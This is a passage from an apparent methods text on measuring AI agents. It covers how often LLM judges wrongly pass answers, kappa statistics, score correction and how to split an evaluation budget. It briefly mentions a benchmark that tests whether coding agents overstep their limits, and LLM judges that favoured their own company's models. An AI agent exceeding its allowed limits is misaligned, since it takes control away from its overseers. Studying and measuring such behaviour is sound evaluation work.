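In the last row, the graders never pass the same answer, but their raw agreement is still 90% because both reject most answers. If the scores of 5.8% and 8.33% on OpenAI-Proof Q&A were correct, a grader that rejected everything would have agreed with a perfect grader more than 90% of the time.

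When passes or violations are rare, a few verdicts can change kappa a lot. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tests whether coding agents overstep their limits, one LLM judge had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on file reading. On two rare kinds of violation, its kappa was slightly below zero even though its raw agreement was high. Seegers and colleagues reported exact agreement alongside alpha for a similar reason. The four counts behind these statistics (both pass, both fail, and each grader passing alone) are more useful than the statistics themselves because readers can use them to calculate how often a judge accepts a wrong answer.

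### Twenty-four explanations of eight bugs

The closest evidence on bug explanations comes from Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*. They translated 12 bugs from open-source Java projects into Python and had language models explain why a test failed. To check their LLM judges, they showed 12 people, mostly computer science graduate students, three gpt-5-mini explanations of each of eight bugs. The participants could see a short description of the real cause and marked each explanation as passing or failing on four criteria.

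Three models then graded the same explanations. Their agreement with individual participants averaged 86% on identifying the problem, 74% on explaining the causal chain, and 88% on giving usable next steps, but only 58% on brevity. Porbeck and colleagues conclude that LLM judges are a reliable substitute for people on the first three criteria.

They don't report kappa, but it can be calculated from their agreement figures and pass rates.

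| Criterion | Participants' pass rate | Agreement with each judge | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 91% | 82% to 90% | 0.06 to 0.16 |
| Explains the causal chain | 78% | 71% to 77% | −0.02 to 0.01 |
| Gives usable next steps | 90% | 85% to 90% | 0.00 to 0.13 |
| Is brief | 58% | 57% to 59% | −0.01 to 0.07 |

Agreement on the first three criteria was high mainly because both participants and judges passed almost everything. A program that passed every explanation would have agreed with the participants at least as often as any judge did. One judge, Grok-4.1-fast, passed all 24 explanations on the next-steps criterion.

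The published figures imply that, on each of the first three criteria, at least half of the participants passed each explanation. A perfect judge would also have passed them all and had a kappa of zero, so this result doesn't show that the judges were bad. Because the study had no explanation that most participants considered wrong, it can't show how often a judge would accept a wrong one, which matters most on a benchmark where most answers are wrong.

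A second experiment gives better evidence that the judges' scores are informative. Porbeck and colleagues gave the explanations to a model that tried to fix the bug. In the largest set of trials with DeepSeek-V3.2, 89% of fixes passed the failing test when the explanation was in the top quarter by score, compared with 34% in the bottom quarter and 50% with no explanation. However, some of the 12 bugs are probably easier both to explain and to fix, which would produce part of this gap even if the scores were uninformative. Also, the same model wrote, scored and used the explanations.

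### A judge's agreement with itself and with other judges

A judge may change its verdict when it reads the same answer again. Porbeck and colleagues asked each judge for 12 verdicts on every explanation. Gpt-5-mini gave the same verdict all 12 times on only 33% to 38% of the explanations, depending on the criterion, compared with 83% to 92% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 92% to 100% for Grok-4.1-fast. A single verdict from gpt-5-mini differed from its usual one about 9% of the time. Grok-4.1-fast reached 100% on the next-steps criterion because it passed every explanation.

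Repeated readings can thus reveal a careless judge but not a consistently wrong one, and comparing different judges can reveal more. In *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents investigate a copy of a hacked server's disk, explain how the attack happened and propose repairs. Judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored the reports against 280 checkpoints. Each judge awarded up to three points for finding a problem, supporting it with evidence and attributing it to the right root cause, and up to two for the proposed repair.

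Each pair of judges gave the same score on 72% to 75% of checkpoints. They differed mainly in strictness, and OpenAI's model gave the lowest scores. None clearly favoured its own company's agents. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) also attributes disagreements among three judges to strictness. Pairwise kappa among those judges ranged from 0.58 to 0.77.

Judges can agree with one another and still be wrong. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) asked LLM judges to predict the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of something to different customers. The kappa between two judges was three to four times the kappa between either judge and the real outcomes. The gap is probably smaller for bug explanations, because comparing an explanation with a reference answer is easier than predicting customers' behaviour. Measuring it would require checking the judges' verdicts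 against verdicts known to be correct.

### Checks against experts on related tasks

LLM judges do well when they can compare an answer with a specific known fault. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a judge decided whether a reported security flaw matched a known one. It agreed with two security researchers on 48 of 50 findings, and wrongly rejected the other two. The researchers also checked every finding the judge accepted in the whole evaluation and found one that it should have rejected. This task closely resembles grading a bug explanation against a reference answer, but 50 findings are too few to measure the judge's error rates precisely.

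Wang and colleagues report similarly strong agreement. A security expert graded ten agents' work on each of 60 checkpoints without seeing the judges' scores. The weighted kappa between the expert and the judges was 0.94, and the judges were slightly stricter. The weights penalise errors by the square of their size, so on the scale from 0 to 3 a one-point error counts a ninth as much as a three-point error. Kappa could therefore be high even though pairs of judges gave different scores on more than a quarter of the checkpoints. Because the study used only one expert, it can't show whether another expert would have agreed.

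*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a larger sample and includes the counts needed to calculate error rates. Its benchmark tests whether agents that operate a desktop computer can find and repair an earlier mistake. People and an LLM judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, graded 245 attempts. To pass, an attempt had to meet every item in a rubric.

| | Judge passed | Judge failed |
|---|---|---|
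| People passed | 22 | 7 |
| People failed | 7 | 209 |

The judge's raw agreement was 94%, but a judge that marked every attempt as unsuccessful would have reached 88%. Kappa was 0.73, slightly below the 0.77 to 0.88 between pairs of human annotators on a similar task. The judge accepted 76% of the successful attempts and 3.2% of the unsuccessful ones.

People and the judge each passed 29 attempts, so the judge's overall score matched the human score of 11.8%. The judge's 14 errors cancelled out overall, but not for each agent. People passed 26.5% of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts and 22.2% of GPT-5.5's, a gap of 4.3 points. The judge passed one more of Opus's attempts and one fewer of GPT-5.5's, which widened the gap to 9.2 points. Grading desktop work from a log of actions differs from grading explanations, but small numbers of passes would have the same effect in both.

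Agreement also depends on the grading scale. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared LLM judges with nine experts on 303 long research reports. It measured agreement by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict. Agreement was 0.72 to 0.76 with pass-or-fail verdicts. Adding a third verdict, "partially satisfied", reduced it to 0.53 to 0.57.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit makes grading more ambiguous. Some of the drop in agreement is expected because chance agreement is lower with more verdicts. A grader who guessed in the right proportions would score about 0.50 with two verdicts and 0.33 with three. Even so, the judges were further from perfect agreement with three. Short examples in the rubric's criteria raised agreement by one to four points, but having a language model rewrite and expand the criteria lowered it by 15 to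 22 points. With pass-or-fail verdicts, judges using the rewritten rubrics did only slightly better than guessing.

Agreement was much lower in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025). Three experts compared two research plans for each of 100 machine learning goals. The majority verdict of three leading models had a kappa of only 0.30 with the experts' consensus. When experts graded plans item by item, they also tended to be lenient, accepting an item if the plan addressed it even imperfectly. A research plan has no known right answer, so this result is more relevant to grading explanations of unsolved bugs than explanations that can be checked against a reference answer.

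Judges can be too lenient even when they have a reference answer and a detailed rubric. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had four models grade 224 high-school students' solutions to maths problems. The models missed the expert's mark by two or more points on 26% to 49% of the solutions. A second person who regraded 50 of them gave the same mark 82% of the time and was never off by two points. Mao and colleagues examined 64 large grading errors by Gemini 3 Pro. In 26, the model misjudged how serious a student's mistake was, often giving partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there, and in 20 it was too forgiving of gaps in the logic.

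The same judges were more accurate on solutions written by language models. Gemini 3 Pro's share of errors of two or more points fell from 28.7% to 12.8%. Agents' bug explanations are also machine-written, which may make them easier to grade than students' solutions. But a judge's error rate on one kind of author's work does not reliably predict its error rate on another's.

### How errors change the score

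Two error rates are enough to calculate how a grader changes a pass-or-fail score. Let p be the true share of right answers, s the share of right answers that the grader accepts, and f the false pass rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Right answers contribute p·s to the observed score and wrong ones contribute (1 − p)·f, so

observed score = p·s + (1 − p)·f

Suppose an agent correctly explains 2% of the bugs in a benchmark, and the grader accepts 90% of right explanations and 5% of wrong ones. The observed score is 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 6.7%. Wrong explanations account for 4.9 of the 6.7 points, or almost three-quarters of the passes. The grader judges about 95% of the explanations correctly, but wrong explanations are so common that accepting 5% of them produces more passes than accepting 90% of the right ones.

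The table uses the same grader throughout.

| True score | Observed score | Share of passes that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 100% |
| 2% | 6.7% | 73% |
| 4% | 8.4% | 57% |
| 20% | 22.0% | 18% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 5% |
| 80% | 73.0% | 1% |

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect judge overstates low scores and understates high ones. The two kinds of error cancel when the true score p equals f/(1 − s + f). For Hu and colleagues' judge this is 33%, which happened to be the true score in their sample. If the true score had been 2%, the same error rates would have given an observed score of 4.7%.

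Grading errors also shrink the measured differences between agents. If s and f are the same for two agents, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by s − f, which is 0.85 here. An agent that explains 4% of bugs appears only about 25% better than one that explains 2%, even though it explains twice as many.

False passes inflate pass@k more than a single-attempt score, because each extra attempt gives the grader another chance to accept a wrong answer. With a false pass rate of 5% and independent errors, an agent that never finds the cause would have a pass@10 of 40%. Wrong rejections lower pass^k more than a single-attempt score, because the grader has to accept every answer. If it independently rejected 10% of right answers, an agent that is always right would have a pass^3 of 73%. Both effects are smaller if the agent repeats one answer and the grader judges it the same way each time.

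### Correcting the score

Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true score:

p = (observed score − f) / (s − f)

With the numbers above, this is (6.7 − 5)/(90 − 5), or 2%. The formula is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on imperfect screening tests. If the grader for OpenAI-Proof Q&A had these error rates, the observed score of 5.8% would correspond to a true score of 0.9%, but OpenAI hasn't published its actual error rates.

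An evaluator has to estimate s and f by having experts check a sample of the judge's verdicts, and at low scores a small sample is almost useless. Suppose experts label 40 explanations as wrong and the judge accepted two of them. The estimated false pass rate is 5%, but the exact 95% interval runs from 0.6% to 17%. If f is 0.6%, an observed score of 6.7% means a true score of 6.8%. If f is 6.7% or more, the agent may not have explained any of the bugs. With 400 wrong explanations and 20 false passes, the interval for f would narrow to about 3% to 8%, but the true score could still be anywhere from zero to about 4%.

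These calculations leave out the uncertainty in s and in the observed score. Lee and colleagues include all three sources in the variance of the corrected score:

variance = [O(1 − O)/n + (1 − p)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ + p²·s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

O is the observed score, n is the number of answers the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right answers that experts labelled to measure the judge's errors. The formula treats the n answers as independent, so repeated attempts at the same tasks need to be handled separately. When p is small, the labelled wrong answers matter far more than the right ones. In the example, the most precise split is about 36 wrong explanations for every right one. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample and using the results to choose the split.

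*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a judge that decided whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. The judge accepted 61 of the 70 pairs labelled similar and 3 of the 94 labelled dissimilar. The study's final intervals account for the uncertainty in both rates, which matters because 3 errors in 94 are compatible with a false pass rate from under 1% to about 9%.

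The correction also magnifies errors when its denominator, s − f, is small. If a judge accepts 60% of right answers (s) and 40% of wrong ones (f), the denominator is 0.2, so the correction multiplies any error in the observed score by five. When s equals f, the judge's verdicts contain no information about correctness and the formula divides by zero.

Applying one set of error rates to several agents can reverse a comparison between them. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works on a new set of answers if the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests that assumption on biology questions. With Mistral Large as the judge, s − f was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. For answers by Gemma 3 12B it was only 0.09, which may be no better than guessing. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the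 same error rates for two models made the more accurate one look worse, and the confidence interval wrongly excluded a tie.

This could easily happen with bug explanations. Suppose two agents each explain 10% of bugs correctly, but one writes more persuasive wrong explanations, so the judge accepts 8% of its wrong explanations and 5% of the other agent's. The observed scores are 16.2% and 13.5%. Correcting both with a false pass rate of 5% gives 13.2% and 10%, which widens the gap between two equally accurate agents from 2.7 to 3.2 points. Evaluators can avoid this by checking a separate sample of explanations from each agent.

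Another method starts from experts' verdicts on a random sample of an agent's answers and uses the judge to adjust for luck in the sample. Suppose experts find 2 right answers in a sample of 100, and the judge passes 7% of that sample but 6.7% of all the agent's answers. The simplest version of the method subtracts the 0.3-point difference, lowering the estimate from 2% to 1.7%. Fiedler found that a refined version, called PPI++, was more dependable than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the judge was poor. The estimate is still very uncertain when the sample is small, because two right answers in 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 7%.

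All of these methods treat the expert's verdict as the truth. Claude Sonnet 5 matched one of the truck engineers on all 12 cases, so its false pass rate against that engineer would be zero. Measured against the stricter engineer, it wrongly accepted five of eight failures, or 63%. Statistical correction offers no way to choose which engineer to use as the standard.

### What a panel of judges removes

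A panel can reduce errors that judges make independently. Suppose three judges each accept 90% of right explanations and 5% of wrong ones, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority accepts 97% of right explanations and 0.7% of wrong ones. The agent that explains 2% of bugs would then have an observed score of 2.7% instead of 6.7%. But if all three judges accept the same wrong explanations and reject the same right ones, the score stays at 6.7%.

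Model judges share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The reference answer for each of the 1,000 items was the most common verdict among 100 people. If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%.

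Kohli measures how much a panel adds by its effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

The errors of the nine judges have an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the figure above 2.6. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9% of the time.

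Some of those errors may come from ambiguous sentences, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. Bug explanations with a precise reference answer should be less ambiguous. Comparing a panel with the best judge is somewhat unfair to the panel, since an evaluator can't know which judge is best without expert labels. The nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy, so the panel beat a randomly picked judge by 4.5 points on average.

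Asking one model to vote several times usually helps less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between repeated votes by the same model. Going from one vote to five raised one small model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Repeated votes are more useful when a judge's verdicts often change between readings, as gpt-5-mini's did in Porbeck and colleagues' study, but they can't correct an error the judge usually makes.

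Adding a judge of a different kind can reduce bias. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), which tested judgements of sentiment and toxicity, found that average bias fell as the panel grew, with the largest improvement from one judge to two. Averaging a strict judge's score with a lenient judge's score gives a result between the two, but the average is accurate only if their biases cancel out. Even very different judges may make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that a panel of three LLM judges repeated 73 of 84 confident errors made by another type of grading model.

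Judges of bug explanations may also rely on the same incomplete reference answer. If it omitted a real cause, every judge that followed it would reject an explanation naming that cause, and adding more judges would only make the rejection look more certain.

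## How to divide a budget among tasks, attempts and grading

New tasks, repeated attempts and expert graders all cost money, so spending more on one leaves less for the others. The four views differ largely over which to spend on. The formula that splits a score's variance between tasks and attempts can help evaluators decide, once it also includes grading.

### A third term for grading

Suppose a grader reads each answer G times and the score is the average of all the verdicts. With N tasks and K attempts per task,

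variance of the mean = B/N + W/(N·K) + σ_g²/(N·K·G)

B is still the variance between tasks, and W the variance between attempts at the same task. The new quantity, σ_g², measures how much verdicts on the same answer vary. If a grader passes an answer in a fraction q of its readings, the variance for that answer is q(1 − q), and σ_g² is the average of these variances over all answers. In Porbeck and colleagues' study, gpt-5-mini's single verdicts differed from its usual ones about 9% of the time, so its σ_g² would be at most about 0.08. A grader that always repeats its verdict has a σ_g² of zero, even if the verdict is always wrong.

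With one attempt per task and one grading per attempt, the three variances add up to P(1 − P), where P is now the average observed score. The usual standard error for a single run therefore already includes random variation in grading.

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula with a fourth term for differences in strictness between LLM judges. Only using more judges can reduce that term. With five models as judges on MT-Bench, a set of 80 chat questions, it made up over 94% of the variance when one judge graded one answer per question. Zhu and colleagues recommend rotating the judges through the answers, which takes no more judge calls than using a single judge. With five calls per question, a single judge disagreed with the full panel about the best model in 51% of simulated comparisons, and rotation reduced this to 20%. The judges rated MT-Bench answers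 from 1 to 10, which leaves more room for differences in strictness than pass-or-fail verdicts do, so the effect may be smaller for bug explanations graded pass or fail.

None of these terms covers an error that shifts the average, such as a broken task, a tight memory limit or a mistake that every judge makes. Averaging repeated verdicts doesn't lower the false pass rate. If a judge passes each wrong explanation in 5% of its readings, wrong explanations still get an average score of 5% after a hundred readings.

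### Twenty debugging problems

In this invented example, an evaluator has $3,000 and 20 debugging problems, and can't get more problems. An agent explains 6% of such problems correctly, with B = 0.03 and W = 0.026. An attempt costs $20, a reading by an LLM judge costs $1, and a reading by an expert costs $30. The judge accepts 90% of correct explanations and 5% of wrong ones. Its errors are independent from one reading to the next, which is the best case for grading the same answer repeatedly. The expert makes no errors.

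The typical errors below combine the standard error with the distance between the average score and the true 6%. (They are the square root of the sum of the two squares.)

| Division of the $3,000 | Average score | Typical error, these 20 problems | Typical error, all such problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 attempts per problem, one judge reading each | 10.1% | 4.7 points | 5.7 points |
| 6 attempts, five judge readings each | 10.1% | 4.4 points | 5.5 points |
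| 3 attempts, one expert reading each | 6.0% | 2.1 points | 4.4 points |
| 6 attempts, one judge reading each, expert rereads the passes | 5.4% | 1.6 points | 3.8 points |

In the first row, the standard error for these 20 problems is only 2.2 points. But false passes add 4.7 points to the average score and wrong rejections subtract 0.6, so the score is 4.1 points too high however many attempts the evaluator buys. Having an expert read every answer removes that bias and more than halves the error, even though it leaves money for only 60 attempts instead of 140.

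The last design is better still. The judge passes about 12 of the 120 answers, almost half of them wrongly. An expert can reread all 12 for about $360, which leaves only the judge's wrong rejections uncorrected. This review is cheap because the score is low. If the agent solved most of the problems, the expert would have to read many more passes and would find few errors.

The error for all such problems stays near 4 points in the best designs because the test has only 20 problems.

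### Five hundred coding tasks

A coding benchmark with the same $3,000 budget needs a different division. Suppose an attempt costs $2, tests grade each fix at almost no cost, and σ_g² is close to zero. The agent has the values estimated earlier for DeepSWE-preview on SWE-bench Verified, which are a score of 34.4% and B and W of about 0.113 each.

| Division of the $3,000 | Standard error, these 500 tasks | Standard error, all such tasks |
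|---|---|---|
| 500 tasks, 3 attempts each | 0.9 points | 1.7 points |
| 500 tasks, 1 attempt each, tests run three times (about $1,000) | 1.5 points | 2.1 points |
| 500 tasks, 1 attempt each, expert reads 66 of the passing fixes | 1.5 points | 2.1 points |
| 1,500 tasks, 1 attempt each | not applicable | 1.2 points |

Running the tests again gains nothing, and expert reading gains little. Reading all 172 passing fixes would cost $5,160, yet the wrong fixes that Yu and colleagues found had raised scores by only about 0.75 points per agent. In the debugging test, by contrast, $360 of expert time removed an error of more than 4 points. The evaluator here should spend the money on new tasks if comparable ones exist, and otherwise on more attempts at the existing ones.

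An evaluation doesn't have to repeat every task. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* tested attempting every task once and then repeating a random subset, using recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. For 15 of 16 model configurations, this gave narrower confidence intervals on average than choosing the same number of attempts completely at random. The median reduction in width was 30.6%.

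Auditing the tasks may be worth more than any of these purchases. If a tenth of the tasks rejected every correct fix, this agent's score would be about 3.8 points too low. An audit is also a one-time expense that makes the score of every agent tested later more accurate.

### Measuring which source is larger

The best division depends on B and W, which evaluators can estimate from repeated attempts. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, summarise the two with the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

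ICC = B / (B + W)

An ICC near 1 means that almost all the variance comes from differences between tasks, so repeated attempts add little. With K attempts per task, the variance is ICC + (1 − ICC)/K times what it is with one attempt. Five attempts cut the variance by 56% when the ICC is 0.304, but by only 18% when it is 0.774. Those ICCs are the lowest and highest that Mustahsan and colleagues found on GAIA, a set of general assistant questions, with 64 attempts per question. On 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts, the ICC ranged from 0.496 to 0.735.

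Mustahsan and colleagues also use the ICC to measure consistency, which can be misleading. The table shows their results on GAIA's hardest questions, with within-task variances calculated from the other published figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Between-task variance | Within-task variance | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.019 | 0.043 | 0.304 |
| GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.160 | 0.094 | 0.629 |

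GPT-5's results on the same question varied more than twice as much as GPT-4o's, so the conclusion that GPT-5 is more consistent is wrong. GPT-5 has a higher ICC because it solved some questions reliably and failed others, while GPT-4o failed nearly everything. The ICC is a good guide to how useful repeated attempts will be, but the within-task variance measures consistency directly.

For GPT-4o on these questions, their estimates also fell from 0.428 with two attempts to 0.304 with 64. This is partly because their formula for B uses the raw variance of the task averages, which includes some chance variation from the attempts. Subtracting W/K would correct this and make small samples more useful.

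### How much repeated runs differ

A coding agent's results can vary a lot between attempts at the same task. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) tests coding assistants on 16 Java scenarios, each with a neutral and a rude simulated user, for a total of 32 test points. Its quality index runs from 0 to 100 and averages six equally weighted parts: the share of test points that pass formal verification (tests and other automatic checks) and five marks from an LLM judge.

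Podivilov and colleagues ran the same GLM-5.1 setup five times. The index averaged 67.28 with a standard deviation of 0.94, and formal verification accounted for 60.5% of the index's variance. The agent passed 15 points in all five runs, failed one in all five, and had mixed results on the other 16.

The index is steady partly because it averages six measures. The pass counts for the 32 points imply an ICC of about 0.37 and a run-to-run standard deviation of about 6 percentage points in the pass rate. A benchmark that reported only this pass rate would look much less stable. The choice of judge also affects comparisons between agents. When GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same pairs of attempts, they chose different winners in 23% of them, and each more often favoured its own company's model.

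Other studies also found large differences between attempts. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, differences between attempts accounted for 40% to 80% of the variance in measures graded by a language model, more than differences between scenarios did. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues ran coding agents on four scientific tasks and varied the model, the time limit, the information in the prompt and two other settings. In 42% of configurations, the agent finished the task in some of its five runs but not in others. Among runs in which the agent made a genuine attempt, 53.9% of the variance in scores was between runs of the same configuration.

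Wiedmann and colleagues recommend about five runs to compare configurations. They estimate that averaging five runs instead of using one would raise the share of variance that reflects real differences between configurations from 46% to 81%. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, by contrast, the choice of tasks mattered more.

### Paying for another harness

If the goal is to find the best model regardless of harness, more tasks or attempts may be the wrong way to spend the budget. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 30,000 attempts on nine benchmarks, most of which had only two harnesses. It measured reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that score differences come entirely from lasting differences between the things compared.

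Rankings of fixed combinations of model and harness had a reliability of 0.935 to 0.994. Rankings of the models themselves had a reliability of only 0.148 to 0.841, because a model that does well in one harness may do worse in another. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had so few harnesses, but in any case, researchers can't learn how a model performs in other harnesses by repeating tests in one.

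For rankings across many kinds of work, Hardy and colleagues recommend running a few tasks from each of several benchmarks. They project that about 14 tasks from each of nine benchmarks would give a usable ranking for $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set.

### Comparing two agents task by task

Evaluators can make a comparison more precise at no extra cost by pairing the results. They give both agents the same tasks, subtract one agent's score from the other's on each task, and average the differences. For N tasks,

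variance of the average difference = (s_A² + s_B² − 2·cov) / N

where s_A² and s_B² are the variances of each agent's scores across tasks, and cov is their covariance, which is positive when the agents tend to succeed on the same tasks.

Suppose agents A and B attempt 500 tasks once each. Both pass 300, both fail 135, only A passes 40 and only B passes 25, so A leads by 68% to 65%. The standard error of the difference is 1.6 percentage points if the results are paired by task, and 3.0 if the scores are treated as coming from different tasks. McNemar's test uses only the 65 tasks where the agents' results differed. If the agents were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 25 would occur about 8% of the time, so the lead is suggestive but not conclusive.

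The differences can also show that a lead depends on a single task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a test of two configurations on five tasks, in which one led by an average of 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, but by 0.300 on one task. If the five tasks counted equally, that task added 0.060 to the average lead, more than the whole lead, and the other configuration was slightly ahead on average across the remaining four.

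The book's author then ran each configuration three more times. The average lead fell to 0.0035, with a 95% interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074. On the task that had produced the lead, both configurations scored 0.800 every time. The correct analysis is to average each configuration's three repeats on each task before subtracting one configuration's average from the other's, which leaves five differences, one per task.

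Pairing is valid only if both agents receive the same task under the same conditions. In another of the author's designs, one configuration received an altered copy of the code and the other received the original, so the results weren't valid pairs even though the task names matched. Pairing also requires results for each task, so two overall percentages from a leaderboard aren't enough.

### Choosing a cheap subset

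Developers who change an agent every day can't practically run a full benchmark each time. *DeltaSelect* (Conn, 2026) proposes a way to choose a small set of tasks for comparing successive versions of one agent. It uses published results from DeepSWE, the 113-task benchmark that Luu criticised. DeepSWE gives each agent four attempts per task.

The method first looks for tasks on which a single attempt is informative. For each task, it draws one of the four attempts made by each of up to 50 combinations of model and reasoning effort, then correlates the results with the combinations' full benchmark scores. It repeats the draw 10,000 times and ranks the task by the fifth percentile of the correlations, so a task ranks highly only if almost any draw would track the full score. The fifth percentile reached 0.50 for only 22 of the 113 tasks.

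The method gives each attempt partial credit for the share of new tests it passes, and uses a fitted line to convert each task's result to the scale of the full score. Finally, it goes down the ranking and adds every task that still fits the budget. The developer then keeps the tasks and the scoring fixed.

To estimate the savings, Conn compared Claude Opus 5 at medium effort with Gemini 3.6 Flash at high effort, which score 20.3 points apart on the full benchmark. The two models' published attempts cost $3,063.63 in total. Conn projects that one attempt at each of nine selected tasks would show a significant difference for $113.08, about 1/27 of that cost. Much of the saving comes from making one attempt instead of four, since one attempt at each of 109 tasks would cost $740.58.

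The projection is optimistic. Its p-value of 0.047 means the expected difference is only just significant, so a real test would reach significance only about half the time. Detecting the difference 80% of the time, the standard used in the earlier power formula, would take roughly twice as much data. Conn also used the same published results to rank the tasks and to test the selection, and didn't compare it with a random selection of equal cost.

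Published scores didn't carry over to another harness. On eight selected tasks, one model had a converted score of −0.54% in the benchmark's harness (the fitted line can go below zero) and 20.43% in Codex. Conn then used those tasks to revise a set of agent instructions over 13 evaluations, for $27.86 in total. The final version cost 58% less to run than the first and scored 5.9 points higher, but chance could easily explain the higher score (p = 0.33). Conn doesn't present the method as a way to rank models or measure general ability, and warns that repeated development on a few tasks can fit an agent to those tasks.

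Small subsets work less well for close comparisons. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed published results to find how many tasks an evaluator needs to tell which of two agents scored higher on the full benchmark. Huang allowed at most 5% wrong verdicts in either direction and at most 25% undecided comparisons. Meeting these limits took 15% of the tasks for AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, 25% for τ-bench and 90% for SWE-bench Verified. For SWE-bench Lite, 95% was not enough, though requiring a lead of 5 or 10 points reduced the number needed.

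### What a report should state

Readers can check most of the calculations in this section if a report gives the following information. Current system cards and leaderboards include some of it.

- **Tasks.** The report should give the version and number of tasks, list any exclusions, and publish the result of every attempt. Epoch AI states that it leaves out 16 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI published no verdicts on individual tasks from its audits.
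- **Attempts per task.** Terminal-Bench 2.1 requires at least five trials per task for its leaderboard, according to Conn. Google states that its SWE-Bench Pro score averages five runs. OpenAI gives the number of attempts for CVE-Bench but not for OpenAI-Proof Q&A.
- **Spread.** The AgentLens leaderboard gives the standard deviation between runs for only one of its 17 entries, although some neighbouring entries are less than a point apart.
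- **Interval.** A report should say whether its margin of error covers only these tasks or all tasks of the kind. The GPT-5.5 card gives margins for the AI Security Institute's results. *SWE Atlas* gives margins too, but they are too narrow.
- **Harness and limits.** These include the prompts, tools, memory and time allowed. Terminal-Bench lists results for the same model in different harnesses, and the choice of harness changed GPT-5.5's score by 5.1 points.
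- **Pass rule.** *SWE Atlas* requires an explanation to meet every item in its rubric. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the cause an answer to OpenAI-Proof Q&A must identify.
- **Grader and its checked error rates.** A report should name the grader and give the number of right answers it rejected and wrong answers it accepted in a check against experts. Podivilov and colleagues name their judge, GPT-5.4, but leave a formal comparison with people to future work. Mustahsan and colleagues propose a standard "Evaluation Card" with a field for scoring rules but none for the grader's error rates.
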